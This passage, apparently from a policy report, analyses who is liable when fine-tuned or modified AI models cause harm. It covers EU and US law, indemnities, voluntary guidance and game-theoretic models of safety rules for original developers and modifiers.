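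### Who controls an open-weight model

A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the cause was software or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes authorising someone else's modification or being able to supply updates. A developer that runs a customer's fine-tuning job on its own servers fairly clearly has this control, so it can still be liable along with the customer.

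Open-weight models are harder to classify. The developer can't update copies on other people's computers, but a permissive licence expressly allows people to modify the model, which looks like authorisation. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of other components merely by making it possible or failing to forbid it. They don't specify whether a general licence to modify counts as consent. If it does, open-weight developers could remain responsible for changes they never saw, which would give them a strong reason to write stricter licences. A court might well avoid that result by requiring consent to a particular change.

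The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market. If the medical company builds its chatbot on a model from a university project, the patient can sue the company but not the university.

The exemption does not cover all software supplied free of charge, because a product can be commercial even if nobody pays for it. Supplying software in return for personal data usually makes it commercial. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service may therefore be liable. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people may use the model, so the software may not count as free and open-source under the directive.

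The directive does little for the deepfake victim. It doesn't apply to a hobbyist who uploads a model without any commercial purpose. It also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. An invasion of privacy alone doesn't qualify, nor does a purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand. The company is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses a customer's money.

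### How far national laws are in place

A directive does not bind companies directly, so each member state must write it into national law, in this case by 9 December 2026. Many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, found that as of late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

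If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not help the patient if that law clearly excludes software.

National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) notes that Finland's draft doesn't let manufacturers argue that science could not yet have discovered the defect. Most other drafts allow this defence, but it wouldn't help the medical company much, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what a small firm happened to know.

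Northern Ireland must implement the directive too, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. In the rest of the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs strict liability. It covers "goods" and doesn't clearly include downloaded software. The Law Commission of England and Wales has been reviewing that law since 2025.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

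In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove, mainly through a presumption about causation. If the patient could show that the company had breached a relevant duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the chatbot's answer, and that the answer had injured him, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the answer. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court found this link excessively difficult to prove. The directive would not have created strict liability or reversed the whole burden of proof.

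The proposal would also have helped people decide whom to sue. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence before a claim began, if the potential claimant had already asked and been refused. The order could also have covered a modifier who had taken over the provider's duties under the AI Act. Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a victim can demand evidence only after suing, and only from the defendant. Pre-trial disclosure and orders to third parties depend on national law.

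The proposal also differed in scope. It covered any loss for which national negligence law provides compensation, and it let companies benefit as well as individuals. A business that suffered a cyberattack through a modified model could have used it, and in principle the deepfake victim could have too. The presumption would have applied to private, non-professional users only in limited cases, such as when the person had materially interfered with how the system operated. That might have included a hobbyist who altered a model, but someone would first have had to identify him.

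The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. I find this reply incomplete because the AI Act lets authorities fine a company but doesn't compensate the injured patient.

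### Altered products in American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential statement of the rules, makes a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change". Manufacturers therefore often argue that someone else altered the product after it left the factory.

New York's courts have applied this defence in cases that resemble the removal of a model's safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand after his employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. The court held that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for the altered design, even if it could have foreseen the change. By this reasoning, a developer whose model refuses dangerous requests would not be liable for the design after someone else removes the refusals.

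Later decisions limited the defence. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court allowed a claim that a forklift was defective because it was sold with a removable overhead guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost part of his arm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer that is not liable for the altered design might still have to warn people about the danger of using the machine without its guard.

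Refusals in an open-weight model are much easier to remove than a steel gate, which makes *Lopez* attractive to a claimant. The developer would reply that it never intended anyone to run the model without refusals. Courts in other states, such as New Jersey, give more weight to whether the manufacturer could reasonably foresee the alteration. That test is worse for open-weight developers, because they know people will remove refusals within days of a release.

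### Google as a supplier in Garcia v. Character Technologies

American law also has a separate rule for component suppliers. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the final product and the integration made the product defective. A supplier that sells standard parts and has no role in designing the final product doesn't have to check what every buyer builds.

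The best-known attempt to apply this to AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app, killed himself in 2024. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked, alleging that Google had contributed technology and other resources to the chatbot.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites the case as treating an entire chatbot as a product, and notes that Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. Conway also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

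The court ruled on Garcia's allegations before they had been proved. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether Google was responsible. The reasoning also depends on a close relationship between the two companies. A developer whose engineers help a customer fine-tune a hosted model could be in a similar position. A developer that only publishes weights takes no part in what happens afterwards, so a claimant would have to prove that the model was defective from the start.

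Legislators have begun to mention modifiers explicitly. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not divide responsibility between developer and modifier, and defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that other parties were at fault.

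The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as a developer. The bill would also limit developers' ability to escape liability through their contracts with deployers.

### Proving that the modification mattered

Even with a clear rule about who is responsible, the patient has to show that the modification caused his injury. Experts can gather evidence by asking the original and modified models the same question many times and comparing the answers. This kind of evidence is rare in other accidents.

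Suppose the original gives a dangerous answer a proportion p₀ of the time and the modified model does so a proportion p₁ of the time. If the modification only added dangerous answers, the probability that it was responsible for a particular one is

**(p₁ − p₀) / p₁**

If the original model gives dangerous answers in 2% of trials and the chatbot does in 40%, this gives (40 − 2) / 40, or 95%, so the patient has a strong case against the company. If the figures are 30% and 45%, the result is 33%. That falls short of the "more likely than not" standard in English and American civil courts, and many continental courts set a higher standard. The patient would then have a better case against the original developer, whose own model was already giving such answers.

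The modification matters less when an attacker asks repeatedly than when they ask once. An attacker who asks the 30% model ten times, with independent results, has a 97% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. With the 45% model, the chance is over 99%, so the modification accounts for less than 3% of the risk. A modifier can therefore argue that the change made little difference if the original model already gave dangerous answers fairly often, but not if they removed nearly all refusals from a robust model.

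Such tests are possible only if somebody kept the exact version of the modified model, its standing instructions and its settings. The Product Liability Directive gives companies a reason to keep them. Once the patient has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both, if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. Breaking a safety rule can trigger another presumption against it.

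When a criminal misuses the model, a defendant in a negligence case can often argue that the deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Under the directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. But the victim must still prove the defect, and a court may decide that the public can't expect a general-purpose model to withstand every determined criminal.

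### Indemnities and modifiers who cannot pay

Companies often decide in advance who will bear such losses. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's costs if someone sues. A developer could require the medical company to indemnify it against any claim that results from fine-tuning. Open-source licences usually give the developer less protection. Apache 2.0, for example, disclaims warranties and most of the developer's liability to the people who use the software under the licence.

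The directive expressly provides that these terms don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them, and it forbids national laws that cap what he can recover. An indemnity can therefore only move the loss from one company to another afterwards. Contracts have more influence where the directive doesn't apply. For example, ActuIA notes that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client.

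The directive makes one concession to small software makers. A larger manufacturer that uses a small firm's component can make a binding agreement not to recover compensation from that firm. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, in Germany's case because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. The rule does not help the medical company if its supplier is a large developer, because it protects small suppliers, not small customers.

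An indemnity is also worth only as much as the company behind it. Under the directive, parties that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the patient's loss is €600,000, a court considers the medical company two-thirds responsible and the developer one-third, and the company has only €100,000:

| | Patient receives | Medical company pays | Original developer pays |
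|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | €300,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Joint and several liability | €600,000 | €100,000 | €500,000 |

Joint liability protects the patient by making the developer bear the risk that its customers cannot pay damages. But it applies only if the developer is also liable, so if the developer's model had no defect, the patient gets €100,000.

A company that can't afford to pay for the harm it might cause also has less incentive to be careful. For example, a company with €100,000 in assets might have a 1% chance of causing €5 million of harm. The expected harm is €50,000, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is €1,000. It has no financial reason to buy a €10,000 test that would remove the risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

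Compulsory insurance would help, particularly if insurers insisted on safety tests before providing cover. EU law already requires makers of medical devices to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, and this requirement would apply to the medical company if its chatbot counts as a device. For other modifiers, insurers have little claims history to base prices on. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability for those who deploy AI agents could deter people from using them if nobody can insure the risk.

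Insurance doesn't help when the victim can't find the deepfake maker. The directive's rule about distributors was written for untraceable manufacturers, and a username would probably not be enough to identify one. But a site where hobbyists share models for free is unlikely to qualify as a distributor of their work, and platforms that act only as intermediaries have a separate exemption. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each AI agent to an identifiable legal person, but the deepfake maker would not sign up.

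The remaining option is a compensation fund, which the directive allows member states to use to pay victims when the liable party is insolvent or nobody can be held liable, preferably without using taxes. A levy on large developers or hosts could pay for it. The victim would get some money, but the deepfake maker would have no additional reason to stop.

### What it could mean to clarify liability

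Proposals to clarify liability for modified models are common but often vague. Clarifying it could mean defining substantial modification better. A law could say that a change is substantial if the modified model fails a recognised safety test that the original passed. This definition would cover a cheap removal of safeguards but not a harmless change in writing style, regardless of what the developer had foreseen. However, it would depend heavily on the quality of the test.

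A legislature could also let courts presume that fine-tuning caused a model's failure to refuse if the company that fine-tuned it can't produce test results from before and after. This would give companies a reason to test, whereas negligence law can discourage them from looking for problems. The presumption should be rebuttable, because the original model may have given the same answer.

Better access to evidence is probably the most useful reform for the patient. He needs the original developer's test results and the modifier's records, and he may need both before he knows which company to sue. Reviving the early disclosure rule from the AI Liability Directive would give him this access without making anyone newly liable. The main drawbacks are legal fees and the risk to trade secrets, though courts can limit that risk by restricting who sees the documents.

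Legislators could also settle who pays an insolvent modifier's share of the damages. This is more a policy choice than a clarification of the law, and it would be more honest to debate it as a question of whether developers should insure the public against harm caused by their customers.

New wording also creates new disputes. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the directive's presumptions. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", so a patient might find it easier to win the same case in Finland than in Germany.

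### Dividing liability according to control

Several scholars would assign responsibility according to what each party could control. In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what the model does and which risks it poses. Zhang would give modifiers a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, separate liability for their data, and responsibility for new abilities that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Modifiers would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

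This fits the medical company well, because the company chose the data, could test the result and knew who would use it. The duty to keep records would also make it possible to compare the original and modified models.

Hilbert would divide responsibility among the people who choose a model's objective, train it, deploy it, prompt it and monitor it, according to how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. A deepfake maker who trains a model on one woman's face would bear nearly all the responsibility. The medical company's share is harder to determine because it did some of the training as well as the deployment, and the harm came from a side effect that nobody intended. Hilbert acknowledges that the framework doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when many people build one system, which is the main question for modified models.

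Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position by studying regulation in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Because no single party has complete information about a model, they would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but also consider each of the other parties' contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models, funded the research.

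If liability falls on whoever controls the model when the accident happens, developers can escape it by publishing the weights, and those that monitor their customers most closely face the greatest legal risk. Courts could avoid this by asking what the developer could have done before release, such as filtering its training data or testing the model after hostile fine-tuning.

Control is also a matter of degree, so each case could require experts to argue about percentages. A large developer can afford to argue for years, but an injured patient can't. The answer may be to let the patient recover full damages from any party whose product was defective, and have the companies use evidence of control to settle their shares afterward. The directive already allows this, since it leaves the division of liability between companies to national law. Developers can fairly object that they would still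 have to pay an insolvent customer's share, but they would do so only where their own model was defective too.

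## Voluntary guidance, codes and commitments

A company that wants to avoid injuries and lawsuits needs to know what counts as careful modification, which few laws explain. Voluntary guidance can explain it, and governments can publish such guidance without passing legislation. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on the misuse of AI models in July 2024 and a much longer second draft six months later.

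### What guidance can do before a law exists

The simplest use of guidance is to name good practice for well-meaning firms like the medical company, which never thought to retest its model.

A government can also use guidance to try out a requirement before making it binding. For example, a regulator considering a mandatory short safety test before and after fine-tuning could first publish the test and ask volunteers to report what it cost and how often the model got worse. If the test took a week and found almost nothing, the regulator could shorten it or drop the idea. Volunteers are probably more careful than other firms, so the results might understate how often fine-tuning causes damage. Williams and colleagues add that such trials could make companies less likely to move abroad to escape a rule.

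Guidance can also help small modifiers get information from developers. A firm with five employees has little influence over a developer with thousands, but it has a better case if it can point to official guidance that developers should share what modifiers need to know. Public bodies could add pressure as customers. Williams and colleagues suggest building on the US Office of Management and Budget's advice to federal agencies on buying AI, which the Trump administration replaced in April 2025. A public hospital, for example, could refuse to buy the medical company's chatbot without test results from before and after fine-tuning, so firms that wanted the contract would have to follow the guidance.

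### Recommendations for modifiers and original developers

Williams and colleagues propose five recommendations for modifiers and eight for original developers. Many of them form pairs:

| Subject | Modifiers should | Original developers should |
|---|---|---|
| Use policies | Choose models with a responsible use policy, and follow it | Publish a policy that lists any prohibited modifications |
| Incidents | Choose models whose developers accept incident reports, and report promptly | Encourage reports about modified versions |
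| Documentation | Choose models with technical documentation, and update it after a change | Share what modifiers need to judge a change, and label versions clearly |
| Risky changes | Avoid them whenever possible | Warn modifiers whose changes seem to have raised risk, develop sturdier safeguards, and tell policymakers which changes are most dangerous |
| Testing | Assess the model if they suspect that risk has increased, and deploy it only if they can make the risk acceptable | Provide or recommend tests for modified models |

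Three of the five recommendations for modifiers are about which model to choose. If many modifiers followed them, developers who published no documentation would lose users, which would also put pressure on developers to publish it. This pressure may be weak, because a small firm often needs the best model it can afford and may not find a well-documented alternative.

The advice on testing has a more serious gap because it applies only when a modifier suspects that a change has increased risk, and the medical company suspected nothing. Guidance for such firms should recommend a test after any fine-tuning, short enough for them to run.

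### What existing documents ask of modifiers

Most existing guidance is mainly for original developers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) sets out seven objectives for them, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how they manage it. One short paragraph covers both modifiers and the firms that build and deploy applications. It recommends that they start from the information the original developer provides, then pay particular attention to reducing misuse risk before deployment and monitoring for misuse afterwards.

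The draft covers only deliberate misuse, so it applies to a stranger who uses the weakened medical chatbot to plan an attack but not to the patient who trusts the chatbot's advice and suffers liver damage.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, has paid more attention to modifiers. It held a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. The resulting paper, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), lists 15 measures and the parties best placed to take them. It uses the term "model adapters" for modifiers, such as the developers of Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned for medicine. In its scheme, adapters share the lead with application developers on safety measures for a particular use, such as output filters and continued testing. They have a supporting role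 in filtering training data, testing for misuse and writing instructions for others. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also includes those who fine-tune open models among the responsible parties.

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer. Under the code, developers should test a model's security before release, and treat a major update as a new version and test it again. This is the closest to the advice the medical company needed, but the tests cover attacks on the system, not whether it gives patients dangerous answers.

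Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework that defines the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the model's risks below that level. The commitments concern the most capable models and contain no separate advice for people who modify those models.

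| Document | What it asks of modifiers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Build on the developer's information, reduce misuse risk and monitor for misuse | Second draft from January 2025, with no known final version or withdrawal |
| Partnership on AI's work on open models | Add safeguards for the particular use, and support testing and data filtering | Published in 2024, with no known revision |
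| UK AI cybersecurity code | Test security before release and after major updates | Published in January 2025, and the basis for a European technical specification since that April |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Nothing specific | Signed in 2024, with no known withdrawal |

### Drafts that stay drafts

Guidance is quick to write, but it can stall without anyone formally cancelling it. The second draft of AI 800-1 took account of comments from more than 70 experts and added material on open models and the supply chain, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Its comment period closed in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the comments as under review in December 2025, and the second draft was still the version on NIST's website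 in March 2026.

The institute behind the draft has since changed its name and some of its priorities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in early November that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, it still issued a new draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" usually means the extra ability people gain from using AI.

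Another NIST draft, AI 800-2, may be more useful to a small modifier. It explains how to run automated benchmark tests and is written for firms that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. Such tests can't answer every safety question, but NIST considers them particularly useful for organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

Other recent American initiatives are less useful to modifiers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. Modifiers therefore can't learn good practice from it.

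In late September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as an instruction to "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering making the terms binding. All six are large companies, and controls on their own work give a small firm little guidance on retesting a model it has downloaded.

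### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is somewhere between guidance and law. The AI Act's duties bind every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not it signs the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet those duties, while other providers have to show this another way.

Unlike following ordinary guidance, signing the Code gives a company advantages in how the European Commission supervises it. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. Other companies have to explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

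The first list of signatories, from August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list, which matters for modification because many modifiers start from Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

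Modifiers have little reason to sign the Code. Hardly any use enough computing power to become providers under the one-third rule, and a firm with no duties under these parts of the Act has no compliance to prove. The Code can still help them get information. Signatories agree to answer requests, normally within 14 days, from companies that build the signatory's model into their own AI systems and need the information to understand what the model can and can't do. That deadline is more useful to a small firm than a general recommendation to share information, but the commitment doesn't cover open-source models that are exempt from the Act's documentation duties.

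### How much modifiers document and test

The best evidence on whether people follow voluntary advice comes from model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 of them in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. Most of the heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card, and developers completed the training section most often. Fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the sections on limitations or evaluation. The data are from 2022 and cover both original and modified models.

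Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, who also studied how licences change from one model to the next, found that model cards tend to get shorter as models pass from one modifier to another, and that modifiers rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Software can record the name of the original model more reliably than a busy person, but it can't supply results for a safety test that nobody ran.

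No one seems to have made a comparable count of safety tests on modified models. Model cards are a poor substitute, because their evaluation sections may cover only performance, and a firm may test for safety without publishing the results. To find out whether its guidance worked, a regulator would therefore have to survey modifiers or test a sample of their models itself.

Liang and colleagues also added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. The association was only moderate, but the prospect of more downloads may persuade some modifiers to write documentation when safety concerns would not.

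Uptake is easier to measure among large developers. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, though the deadline was February of that year. Not all of these well-funded companies kept their public promise to governments on time, so one can't expect much from the thousands of small firms that made no such promise.

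### Who is likely to follow guidance

Srikumar and colleagues distinguish reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions, from intentional misuse, such as deliberately removing safeguards. Guidance is better suited to reckless use, because firms like the medical company have customers and a reputation to protect.

But even willing firms may be unable to follow the guidance. Srikumar and colleagues note that safety measures for a particular use can be expensive for small organisations. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that some tests need scarce experts, and that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded. The medical company could retest its model on questions the model should refuse, but it probably couldn't work out whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon. If guidance asks for both tests, the company may not even run the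 one it can manage.

Developers can also lose users by being cautious. Srikumar and colleagues warn that licences with use restrictions may push people towards models with fewer conditions, which could reduce investment in the safest models. A firm that voluntarily delays a product for testing similarly risks losing users to competitors that don't.

Hobbyists are harder to reach because few read government publications, but advice could appear on the sites where they upload models. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hosts could review a model's documentation before publishing it. They also see drawbacks, since developers often update models many times and a host that approves each upload starts to look like a publisher. A simpler option would be a question on the upload form about whether the modifier had rerun any safety tests.

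None of this would influence people who remove safeguards on purpose, but guidance can influence the companies around them. To curb sexual images made without consent, Srikumar and colleagues suggest that original developers screen their training data, hosts moderate models tailored to produce such images, application developers add detection and reporting tools, and social media platforms limit the spread of the images. The deepfake maker might then have fewer places to post the model.

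## Rules on both original developers and modifiers

Guidance is voluntary, so a government that wants to guarantee a minimum level of safety has to put a legal duty on someone. The modifier seems the natural choice because it decides what the product is for and sells it, though the original developer is easier to find and knows the model better. Companies also respond to the duties of their suppliers and customers, so a rule for modifiers can change how much safety work the original developer does.

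Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied such rules with a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of how self-interested parties respond to one another. In their model, a weak rule that applies only to modifiers can make the finished product less safe than having no rule, while well-chosen rules for original developers and modifiers can raise both safety and profits. They used no data from real companies, so the results depend on the model's assumptions.

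### Two companies and one product

The original developer goes first and brings the model to a safety level β₀. The modifier then raises it to β₁, and customers pay more for a safer product. The companies agree beforehand how to split the revenue, with a share δ going to the developer. In the simplest version, their profits are:

**developer's profit = δ r β₁ − c₀ β₀²**

**modifier's profit = (1 − δ) r β₁ − c₁ (β₁ − β₀)²**

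Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each company. Doubling the work quadruples its cost, on the assumption that companies make the easy improvements first. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, called a floor, for either company or both. If either company opts out, both earn nothing.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. Each extra unit of safety brings the modifier 0.5 in revenue, and its marginal cost is twice the amount of safety it has already added. The modifier therefore adds 0.25, since 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The developer faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

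The table compares this with four sets of floors. The last row is an example from the paper, and the three before it follow from the paper's formulas if the even split stays in place.

| Floor on developer | Floor on modifier | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Modifier earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
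| None | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Why a weak rule for modifiers can backfire

With a floor of 0.49 on the modifier, the developer knows that the finished product will reach 0.49 even if the developer contributes nothing. The modifier must then do all the work, at a cost of 0.49², or about 0.240. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays. The developer collects 0.245 for no work, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. Without the floor, a developer that did nothing would earn only 0.125, because the product would reach only 0.25.

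A floor of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, but some lower floors do more harm. The developer prefers to do nothing whenever half the floor is more than 0.1875, so whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by about a quarter. Floors below 0.375 change nothing, and floors of 0.5 or more can't take safety below its original level. If the developer received only 20% of the revenue, the harmful range would shrink to floors between 0.45 and 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful range exists for every revenue split that gives both companies a share.

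In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, the companies negotiate how to split the revenue after they learn about the floor, and they choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half the safety work, which is just enough to keep the modifier from leaving. Safety still falls to 0.49, and the modifier makes no profit.

A strict floor on the modifier alone doesn't have this problem. With a floor of 1.0, the developer has to contribute at least 0.29, because otherwise the modifier would lose money and quit. The product reaches 1.0, but the developer keeps all the profit. A real company in the modifier's position would have no reserves for a bad year, so such a strict rule could leave few modifiers in business.

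### Why both companies can gain from rules

The companies earn more when the law makes them spend more. Without that requirement, both stop too early because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. A single company that did everything would contribute 0.5 at each stage and earn 0.5 in total. Floors of 0.5 and 1.0 require the same contributions, and the two companies share the profit.

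Without a law, a promise between the developer and the modifier to do the extra work would not be credible. Once the developer has contributed 0.5, the modifier earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise, but 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. If the modifier does that, the developer is left with 0.125, so it has no reason to start. A legal minimum makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly call for regulation. A contract with penalties could also work between two large companies, but it would be harder to enforce against thousands of small customers.

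The researchers also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which the companies choose how much to spend on performance as well as safety. Weak floors aimed mainly at the modifier backfired here too, and the floors that raised both companies' profits put roughly equal demands on them. In further simulations, when only the modifier had a floor, the developer worked on performance alone and left all the safety work to the modifier.

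### A model in which the rule does not backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different result with one model provider and several competing firms. The firms lose money when their products cause accidents, and they can reduce the number of accidents by training the model on more safety examples. The provider can do such training too, but its examples are less relevant to each firm's product:

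**effective safety examples = k + n^ρ**

Here k is the number of examples the firm adds, n is the number the provider adds, and ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth only 100 of the firm's own, although they help every firm.

In Tsoy's model, a weak minimum safety requirement for the firms changes nothing, and a stricter one makes them do more safety work without reducing the provider's. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to competition and bargaining, which their model represents less directly. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's provider does its safety work before it negotiates fees, so a provider that did none would have less to sell, whereas the companies in Laufer and colleagues' model agree on the split before doing any safety work.

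Real markets have features of both versions. A company that hosts a model usually does most of its safety training before customers arrive, as in Tsoy's version. But it often charges everyone the same published price, so a small modifier can't offer to pay more for better safeguards. Regulators should therefore check whether rules for modifiers backfire, for instance by asking whether developers cut their safety budgets after such a rule takes effect.

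The models also give different results for a rule on the original developer alone. In the first model, the modifier adds the same 0.25 regardless of what it receives, so a floor on the developer raises final safety to 0.75. In Tsoy's model, firms aim for a certain total level of safety and do less when the provider does more, so a modest floor on the provider shifts work from the firms to the provider without making the product safer. The product becomes safer only if the floor exceeds the firms' target.

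Tsoy finds that strict floors reduce profits, which could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using the model. Without regulation, the provider may do too little because the firms don't pay it for the full benefit of its work. A subsidy could correct this, though somebody would have to pay for it. The analysis covers everyday accidents, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

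*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) is about benefits to consumers and doesn't model safety, but it also shows how a policy aimed at one level of the supply chain affects the other. Stronger price competition between modifiers reduces their margins, so they fine-tune on less data and their products get worse. In the model, policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only if computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as stopping firms from exaggerating what their products can do, always help. If customers could compare safety test results, modifiers might compete on safety in the same way, but Qian and colleagues didn't test this.

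### What happens when the assumptions fail

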